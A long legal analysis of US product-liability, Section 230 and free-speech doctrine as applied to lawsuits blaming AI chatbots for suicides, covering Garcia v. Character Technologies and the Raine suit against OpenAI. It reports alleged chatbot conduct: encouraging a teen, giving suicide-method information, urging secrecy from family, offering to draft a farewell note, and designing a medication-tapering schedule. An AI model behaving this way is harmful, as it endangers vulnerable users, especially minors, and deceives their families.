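# Product liability, Section 230 and the First Amendment in chatbot suicide lawsuits

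## Liability and free speech law before the chatbot lawsuits (to 2024)

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over the suicides of relatives. The families allege that the chatbots are defective products that caused the deaths. The companies argue that the lawsuits are about words, and that product liability law does not cover words and the First Amendment protects them. No court had ruled on such a claim before *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, so both sides rely on older law about machinery, books, records, games and radio.

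### Negligence, strict liability and wrongful death

The claims are torts, civil wrongs that are mostly defined by state law and for which an injured person can seek money. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The breach must also be the proximate cause, meaning that the harm followed from it closely and foreseeably enough for the law to hold the defendant liable. If the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, the violation can itself establish negligence, a rule lawyers call negligence per se.

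Under strict product liability, a seller is liable if the plaintiff proves that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, even if the seller took every precaution. A defect may be a fault in one unit, a design flaw that every unit shares, or a missing warning about a risk the seller knew or should have known about.

When the injured person has died, close relatives can bring a wrongful death action for their own loss, and the estate can bring a survival action, which is the claim the dead person could have brought. Neither action creates a new theory of fault, so the family must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, and show that it caused the death.

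### How courts decide that a design is defective

A faulty unit is easy to recognize because it differs from the others on the production line, but a bad design is harder to identify because every unit shares it. The California Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader, which raises heavy loads on building sites. Ray Barker, a substitute operator with little training, was lifting lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, but a falling piece struck him. His experts said the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience and the steep ground, and the jury sided with the manufacturer.

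The court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to find a defect only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". It replaced that instruction with two tests, and a plaintiff can win on either:

- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, in a use that the maker intended or could reasonably have foreseen.
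- **Risk-utility.** A design is also defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors may consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have brought.

The risk-utility test exists because buyers often don't know how safe a product could be. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design proximately caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because the manufacturer holds most of the technical evidence. Many other states leave that burden with the plaintiff.

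### What counts as a product

Both tests apply only to products. To decide what counts as a product, courts often turn to the Restatements, summaries of state law published as guidance by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products when they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a company sells them.

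Software fits this definition badly. Customers usually license it rather than own it, the code has no physical form of its own, and a program that runs on the company's servers never changes hands. Courts also borrowed from commercial sales law, where judges tended to treat mass-market software packages as goods and custom programming as a service. For these reasons, courts often classed software as a service, so an injured user had to prove negligence.

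A second obstacle was that ideas might not count as products. Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. They sued the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied California law and upheld a judgment for the publisher entered without a trial. It held that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. The judges reasoned that strict liability discourages some innovation, which society accepts for machines, but that losing new ideas and theories would be much worse. They also refused to make an exception for how-to books, because they saw no workable line between a guide to exercising properly and a guide to living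 well.

The plaintiffs' best argument in *Winter* relied on aeronautical charts, which several courts had already treated as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. The remark about software did not affect the outcome, but people who sue software companies can cite it.

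The Sixth Circuit's *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002) applied the same division to electronic media. Michael Carneal, aged 14, had shot and killed three students at a Kentucky high school, and the victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that he had used. They pointed out that game cartridges and cassettes are tangible objects. The court agreed that a cassette that exploded in someone's hands would be a product. But the parents blamed the images and ideas on the cassettes, and the court would not allow strict liability for those.

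### No duty and no proximate cause

Plaintiffs who fell back on negligence usually failed to establish a duty of care. In *Winter*, the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. The publisher also had no duty to print a warning, because it would have had to check the book to know what to warn about.

The Dungeons & Dragons case came closer to the facts of the chatbot suits. Sheila Watters alleged that the role-playing game had so absorbed her son, Johnny Burnett, that he lost touch with reality and took his own life. She said the manufacturer, TSR, should not have supplied the game to "mentally fragile persons" and should have warned of the danger. In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), the Sixth Circuit upheld a pretrial judgment for TSR. The game's materials did not mention suicide, and Watters had produced no evidence that TSR knew of any risk.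 The judges observed that Watters had seen her son play for years and had not foreseen his death herself. They also thought the only way TSR could keep the game from every vulnerable player was not to sell it.

In *James*, which ended on a motion to dismiss, the same court acknowledged more openly how loose this reasoning is. It called foreseeability "a slippery concept" and conceded that one could predict that someone like Carneal existed. It ultimately treated duty as a policy judgment and gave policy reasons for not imposing one. The court reasoned that people may ordinarily assume that others will not commit crimes. It also noted that in every case the judges had found where a defendant was liable for enabling someone else's crime, the defendant had known of that particular person's dangerous tendency, whereas the game and film companies did not know that Carneal existed.

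A California court made a similar distinction in a suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music. John McCollum, who was 19 and had serious emotional problems, took his own life in 1984 after listening to Osbourne's records for hours. His family argued that the singer addressed troubled young fans directly and that one song, "Suicide Solution", urged them toward suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal on a demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss. The judges noted that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, with no "real time" urging of listeners and no "dynamic interaction" with any particular one.

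In refusing to impose a duty, the courts in all these cases relied on the fact that the company published to the general public and did not know the individual audience member. That reasoning applies only partly to a chatbot, which replies to a particular person as that person types. The Sixth Circuit decisions are also limited as precedents because both were federal judges' predictions of what Kentucky's courts would do, and they do not bind courts in other states.

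Defendants could also dispute causation. The judges in *Watters* held that even a breach of duty would not have been enough for liability, because courts generally treat suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link to the defendant. They recognized exceptions, such as when a jailer fails to protect a prisoner known to be suicidal. The judges in *James* said they would probably have treated the shootings as a superseding cause too, but did not need to decide.

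### The First Amendment and incitement

*McCollum* is the clearest of these cases on free speech because the court relied first on the Constitution and then on tort law. The judges held that constitutional protection for music limits private suits for damages as well as government bans. They quoted the US Supreme Court's view that fear of damages can inhibit speakers more than fear of prosecution.

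The family tried to get around this by arguing incitement, one of the few categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The McCollum family therefore had to show that Osbourne intended his listeners' imminent suicide and that his music was likely to cause it. The judges found neither. No lyric ordered anyone to do anything at a specific time, and they thought that reasonable people do not take song lyrics as literal commands. Even if Osbourne was presenting suicide as an acceptable choice, he had a right to express that view.

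The family also invoked the California statute that makes it a crime to aid or encourage a suicide. The court rejected this claim because it read the statute to require a specific intent that the person die and direct participation in the events leading to the death. Selling records to the public did not meet that standard, even if the sellers knew that some listeners were fragile.

Other courts reached the same result on similar facts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, lists several cases, including suits over an 11-year-old who partially blinded himself copying a stunt from the *Mickey Mouse Club* and a 13-year-old who died copying one from *The Tonight Show*. The Supreme Court declined in October 1992 to revive two more suits against Osbourne over the suicides of teenagers in Georgia, the Los Angeles Times reported in *POP/ROCK*. The Court gave no reasons, and refusing to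 hear a case does not mean it agrees with the lower court's ruling.

These victories set less First Amendment precedent than their number suggests. The trial judge in *Watters* relied on the First Amendment alone, but the appeals court chose to decide the case on other grounds. In *James*, the judges discussed the constitutional problem at length and found that the material fell well short of incitement, but they did not formally decide the question. They were mainly worried about juries. When a legislature restricts speech to protect children, judges can read the statute and check that it goes no further than necessary. They cannot check a negligence verdict this way because nobody knows which missing precaution persuaded the jurors.

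The *James* court also limited its ruling to the ideas and images the parents had complained about, which matters for claims about design. The judges noted that a video game has features that communicate little, such as the way a player controls it, but the parents had not complained about any of those.

### Two cases that plaintiffs won

In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ sent a disc jockey around the city by car and broadcast where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a set condition won cash. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another driver off the highway, killing him. A jury awarded the victim's wife and children $300,000 against one of the teenagers and the station. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975).

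The station argued that it had no duty to control other people's driving. The court answered that this rule covers defendants who only fail to help, whereas KHJ had created the danger itself. The risk was foreseeable, since Steele had noticed cars following him before. The justices also wrote that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

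Later courts read *Weirum* narrowly. The *McCollum* court explained the ruling as a response to live, repeated urging of listeners toward a dangerous act, and suggested that such urging could count as a form of incitement. But *Weirum* remains a decision of California's highest court, so it outranks *McCollum* on California law.

James Perry followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin Press, when he killed three people for hire, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting him. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim and sent it back for trial. The judges reasoned that speech used as a means of committing a crime can be punished like any other means. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* describes the ruling as holding that *Brandenburg* protects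 the abstract teaching that violence is justified but does not protect preparing people to carry it out. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, which left the decision in place.

*Rice* was unusual because Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended murderers to use the book and that the book had assisted Perry. The judges warned that the First Amendment may still block liability in some contexts when a publisher merely knows or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. The case is therefore much less useful to a plaintiff who cannot prove that the defendant had the purpose of assisting a crime.

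### Section 230

Online companies have a further defense in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, which the U.S. Congress wrote in 1996 for services that carry other people's material. Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people through the internet or a similar service. The statute overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat a state tort claim.

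A defendant who relies on subsection (c)(1) must show three things:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. The statutory definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server, and New Media Rights, a nonprofit that gives legal help to online creators, notes that this takes in most websites, forums and social media.
2. The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information.
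3. The information came from another information content provider.

Courts have read Section 230's protection broadly, as the California Supreme Court observed in the defamation case *Barrett v. Rosenthal*. A plaintiff also cannot avoid it by renaming the claim. In *Ninth Circuit Mucks Up 47 USC 230 Jurisprudence….AGAIN!?*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2009) quotes the ruling in *Barnes v. Yahoo* that a negligence suit fails, just as a defamation suit does, if it inherently requires a court to treat the defendant as the publisher of someone else's content. The same judges rejected the argument that a website loses its protection once someone reports a problem to it.

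A forum that hosts a stranger's post easily meets all three conditions, but the third is difficult for a chatbot company. The words "in whole or in part" mean that two parties can both be content providers for the same text. At the end of 2024, courts had not settled whether a company is partly responsible for creating the text its model generates.

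## Garcia v. Character Technologies: product or speech, 2024 to January 2026

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI "Characters", many of them modeled on celebrities or fictional figures. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built chatbots at Google, left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, which makes the app. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, both founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had taken his own life that February. She was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide, according to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee.

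Garcia alleged that Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to Characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations were romantic or sexual. He quit his basketball team and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys Targaryen Character what she would say if he could come home right then. The reply was "please do my sweet king", and he died shortly afterwards. Neither message mentioned suicide, though Garcia alleged that Characters had made remarks about it.

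Law360 reported in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* that her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants moved to dismiss in January 2025. Courthouse News reported that Character Technologies cited the earlier suits over Ozzy Osbourne's song and Dungeons & Dragons, and that its lawyer wrote, "the medium makes no difference".

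On May 21, 2025, Senior Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the others proceed (*Order*, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could win if she proved them.

### The design of the app and the ideas in it

Florida's highest court had never said whether an app is a product. It follows an older Restatement that gives only tangible examples, such as a car and a chair, and in new situations it considers the purpose of strict liability and the decisions of other states. Conway accepted the rule from the game and film cases that words and ideas are not products. She then considered two rulings about apps, neither of which bound her. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit the plaintiff, who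 said the app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not any idea in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal magistrate judge recommended also treating a dating app that did not check users' ages as a product, but the parties ended the case before the trial judge acted on the recommendation.

She held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She gave examples of both. The last column of the table below adds a test she did not apply.

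| Garcia's complaint | Conway's classification | Would a fix change the words users receive? |
|---|---|---|
| The app does not confirm users' ages | Design | No |
| The app has no reporting mechanism | Design | No |
| Users cannot exclude indecent content | Design | Yes |
| Characters have human mannerisms | Design | Mostly yes |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content | Yes |
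| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Yes |

The mannerisms are the hardest to classify as product or speech. Some are features of the interface, such as the moving dots that suggest a Character is typing. Others are text, such as stuttering or "Uhm". Garcia also alleged that many Characters insist they are real people. Conway treated that as a design decision when she upheld the claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, although those statements are also text.

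Conway connected the design to the death by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This link is loose, because everything a chatbot generates depends on its design. If that were enough, a plaintiff could turn any complaint about content into one about design. *Brookes* does not help much, because an app can distract a driver whatever its messages mean, whereas Sewell was allegedly harmed by what the replies meant to him.

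The missing age check raises the same problem. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and up, so a check that enforced the rating would have admitted Sewell. Garcia would have had to show that the app should have excluded or restricted 14-year-olds, and the main reason to do so is the content of the conversations.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, Eric Goldman called the line "illusory". He argued that design choices are part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech nonprofit that was not a party to the case, made a similar point in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The brief quoted *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which an Illinois federal judge rejected claims that the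 game platform Roblox was addictive by design and compared them to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument five weeks after Conway's ruling, when it upheld in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But the decision concerned sexual material and did not settle whether a state may require age checks for chatbots in general.

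One difference between a chatbot and a book still favors Garcia. A publisher chooses a fixed text, whereas Character Technologies built a system that writes new text for each user, and the company can make that system safer without reviewing any particular sentence. The line between product and speech therefore works best for precautions that apply whatever a Character says, and worst where the jury would have to decide that a particular message was wrong.

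### Whether output is speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Courts often recognize the rights of listeners, but a party usually cannot rely on somebody else's rights. Conway allowed the company to defend its users' rights because Garcia wanted to restrict the distribution of Character.AI. The Supreme Court had similarly allowed a beer vendor to defend her customers' rights when she challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21.

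The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared Characters with the computer-controlled figures in video games and with people on social media. Conway replied that the important question was how Character.AI resembled those media. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and social media feeds because selecting other people's posts can itself be expressive. In her view, the defendants had not explained what was expressive about "words strung together by an LLM," the large language model that generates a chatbot's text.

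Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett thought an algorithm written to remove posts with a particular viewpoint carries out a human choice about expression. She was less sure about a company that tells an LLM to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts qualify. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the LLM example and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

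This ruling is narrower than a holding that chatbots have no free speech rights, although the law firm Akin Gump titled its note *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, but Goldman and FIRE both pointed out that nobody had argued it was. The dispute was about the rights of users, and Conway left it open because the case was at an early stage and no higher court had settled the point. The company could have raised the argument again after the parties had gathered evidence.

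She also did not decide whether developers have free speech rights in their models' output, because the defendants had relied only on users' rights. Goldman suggested they may have done so because a company that does not claim the output as its own can still deny being the publisher when someone sues it for defamation. He thought the defendants gave up some of their strongest arguments by making that choice.

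Garcia could still have won even if the court had found that the chatbot's output was speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, noted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some speech has no constitutional protection and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

Conway's ruling provides no precedent on Section 230 for either side, although some accounts say she also rejected a Section 230 defense. Her order never mentions the statute or attributes an argument based on it to any defendant, including Google. Character Technologies' motion did not explicitly cite it, according to Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*.

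### Duty of care and emotional distress

Under Florida law, people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken that person into custody, as a hospital may do with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway found no legal authority for that argument.

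Garcia succeeded under a broader Florida rule, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable, general risk to others to take precautions if they can control the risk. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app, and pointed to many allegations that they knew of its dangers. Her reasoning resembles the California ruling against the radio station KHJ, which had also created the danger itself. She did not discuss the policy reasons that led the Sixth Circuit to find no duty in its cases over games and films. She also did not consider whether suicide is a superseding cause, so the defendants could still have raised that argument later.

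The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks. The negligence per se claim relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation can violate that statute, so Conway let the claim proceed without deciding that question.

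The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not allow Garcia to amend it. The claim requires outrageous conduct, which in the judge's earlier rulings had usually meant offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the Characters only through electronic devices. Garcia also had to be the target of the conduct or present when it happened, and she was neither. That requirement would defeat the same claim from most parents who discover a child's conversations only after the death.

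### Google as a component maker

Google did not make or distribute Character.AI, so Garcia sued it on two other theories. One was that Google had supplied a component. A company that makes part of a product can be liable if the part is defective and causes the harm, or if the company substantially helps build the part into the product and this makes the product defective.

Conway held that Google would not be a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot model, which Google had described publicly. But Conway found Garcia's allegations sufficient because they went further. Garcia alleged that people at Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the product could not have existed without the specialized processors Google supplied through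 its cloud service.

Garcia also argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. To show knowledge, she cited research by Google employees into the dangers of its models, and Google's refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 because of safety and fairness concerns. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later app was defective. She also noted that Google had tailored its cloud services to the startup's needs, whereas a social media service is open to anyone.

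Shazeer disputed much of this in a sworn declaration in August 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. He said the model drew on research he had published at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or data. He also said Microsoft and Oracle supplied most of the company's computing power until March 2023. Character.AI launched in 2022, so if he was right, the app existed before Google's cloud deal. Shazeer was a defendant, and no jury tested his account.

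Goldman worried that any company offering a model for others to build on could become strictly liable for the resulting apps, and might stop offering the model. The order does not go that far, because Conway relied on an unusually close relationship between Google and Character Technologies. But she did not say how involved a supplier must be before it can be liable, so ordinary model suppliers remain uncertain about their exposure.

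### Scholars on speech, products and duty

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. They relied partly on developers' rights, but mainly on users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech with AI. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, criticized Conway's ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In an earlier piece for the institute, *Free speech or culpable conduct*, he wrote that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported the motion to dismiss.

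FIRE argued that developers express themselves by choosing training material and adjusting a model's behavior, and that users do so through their prompts. It also pointed out that people already sue AI companies for defamation, which makes sense only if output is speech. It warned that if output had no protection, the government could forbid AI systems to criticize officials.

Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that because developers build models that can produce almost any text, a particular output does not communicate a message the developer had in mind. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), a *Stanford Law Review* article, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argued that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it, and that developers of machine-learning systems do not meet this condition. A University of Colorado law clinic representing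 three youth groups argued to Conway that LLMs generate text by statistical methods and without human intent, according to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The clinic also asked her to wait for evidence before deciding the question, which is close to what she did.

These writers disagree about whether general choices made in training make a particular sentence someone's expression. Character Technologies gave its Characters personalities, but nobody there wrote the last reply to Sewell, which favors Salib on the developer's rights. It is a weaker answer to Volokh and his coauthors on users' rights, because readers can learn from a text or be moved by it even if no one intended its message. FIRE's defamation example shows that some output should count as speech, but not that the First Amendment protects a company from liability for all output.

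Catherine Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) argued that product liability is well suited to AI because it can place the cost of harm on those best able to prevent it. Nina Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) had applied a similar idea to defamation by chatbots. Defamation law examines the speaker's fault, but a chatbot has no state of mind, so Brown proposed asking whether the company could have designed it more safely. Goldman disagrees with this approach and maintains that product liability covers only physical goods, not online content or services.

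Courts rarely hold people liable for careless words outside special relationships, such as that between doctor and patient. Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) considered how far the same caution about duty should apply to AI. Conway found a duty without any special relationship, so an appeals court that shared this caution might have disagreed with her.

### The refused appeal and the settlement

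Defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss until the case ends. Character Technologies and Google asked Conway to allow an early appeal. FIRE supported the request, as did the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in a joint *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway denied four requests to file amicus briefs, calling them unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

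In July 2025 the judge also refused to allow an immediate appeal. She reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals judges would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations, MLex reported in *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

The parties kept gathering evidence. In September 2025 Garcia's lawyers told the court that their most significant evidence of causation was a message Sewell had sent to a Character minutes before his death. The message is redacted in the public version of the filing. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

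Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, according to a January 7, 2026 court filing that Duffy reported on for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, which still needed judges' approval, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

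The parties settled four months before the deadline for gathering evidence, and before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's rulings on speech, products, duty or Google's role. Other judges can cite her order, but none has to follow it, even in her own district.

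## The suits against OpenAI: defect, unlicensed psychology, causation and terms of service, from August 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and took his own life on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the fullest version of the case, the *First Amended Complaint*, that October.

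The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to draft a farewell note. These alleged messages are far more explicit than the last ones in *Garcia*, which did not mention suicide. Other families have copied the structure of the complaint. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, lists the same seven counts:

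| Count | What the Raines must prove | What they seek |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict liability, design defect | The design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was defective and was a substantial factor in his death | Damages for Adam's losses and suffering before death, and punitive damages |
| 2. Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew about or could have known about | Same as count 1 |
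| 3. Negligence, design | A reasonably careful company would have designed the model differently | Same as count 1 |
| 4. Negligence, failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents | Same as count 1 |
| 5. UCL | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent and cost Adam money | A refund of his subscription and a court order changing ChatGPT |
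| 6. Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful conduct caused the death | Damages for the parents' own loss |
| 7. Survival action | Adam could have brought counts 1 to 5 himself | Same as count 1 |

The complaint describes the launch of GPT-4o at length because the negligence counts, unlike the strict liability counts, concern the company's behavior rather than the product. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week. If they prove that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety, they can also seek punitive damages.

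### Conversations that OpenAI's software had flagged

One alleged defect is that ChatGPT did not end conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software had detected a risk of self-harm. The software scores each message by how likely it is to fall into a harmful category. According to Edelson PC, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16.

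Under the consumer expectations test, the Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to befriend a minor and then give him detailed instructions for suicide. The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that this test applies only when people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. For more technical questions, jurors must use the risk-utility test. Jurors could judge the Raines' argument from ordinary experience, but they would find it harder to say when moderation software should end a chat, because few users know the software exists.

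That test favors the family in one respect, because OpenAI would have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The Raines say a safer design was feasible, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted lyrics and books. They also say OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. In May 2024 the company replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to offer crisis resources to people discussing their mental health, but it also "should not change or quit the conversation".

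These comparisons are weaker than the complaint suggests. Refusing a request for lyrics is different from ending a conversation, because the user can keep chatting. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not clearly include a user's confession of despair.

If ChatGPT had ended a conversation only when a message's self-harm score passed 90%, it would have acted on 23 of Adam's messages, compared with 181 at a cutoff of 50%. The lower cutoff would also have cut off more novelists, worried friends and people with nobody else to talk to. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content, but it does not give the rate of false alarms, which a jury would need to weigh the benefits of a lower cutoff against the harms.

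The last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, so a cutoff based on single messages would have missed it. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations and recognized the pattern months earlier. They also cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line. This alternative may be easier to defend than ending the chat, because it still directs the user to help.

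The flags support the failure-to-warn claim because they help show what OpenAI knew. The complaint also quotes a post from the day the Raines sued, in which OpenAI said its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Earlier in August 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on tests with several exchanges. Both disclosures came after Adam's death, so the family must show that OpenAI knew of the problem, or could have known, while he was using the product.

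The Raines must also show that a warning would have made a difference. They say they would have stopped or monitored Adam's use, which is plausible for parents who thought ChatGPT was a homework tool. Alerting parents after a flagged message might have done more than a warning, but that is a design change, so it belongs mainly to the first and third counts.

### Practicing psychology or medicine without a license

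Section 2903 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids practicing psychology without a license. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did this by using open-ended questions and expressions of empathy to change Adam's feelings and behavior. They bring this claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that violates another law. They also call the practice "unfair" because California generally requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives mental health treatment.

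This theory could change how ChatGPT works but would bring the family little money, because the UCL allows refunds and court orders, not damages for a death. The claim depends on how broadly a court reads the licensing statute, which defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship". OpenAI can argue that Adam had no such relationship with a general-purpose chatbot. The family can reply that the chatbot acted as a therapist, whatever the company called it.

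A 2026 suit makes a similar argument about medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a Chinese woman's parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive, which they say amounted to practicing medicine without a license. A personal dosing schedule looks more like professional treatment than sympathetic conversation does, so the theory may be stronger in this case. Her parents still have to prove that she followed the schedule and that it caused her death.

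The licensing argument also helps the Raines respond to a precedent that weakens their negligence claim. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man sued the church whose pastors had counseled him before his suicide. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. It reasoned that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it, and that liability might discourage people from offering help. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is at most a counselor of this kind.

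*Nally* has limits as a precedent, however. California's legislature had deliberately exempted clergy from its licensing rules, but OpenAI would have to find its own exemption. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse, which is different from failing to refer him to someone. *Nally* concerned the duty of care in negligence, so it does not directly block a strict liability claim.

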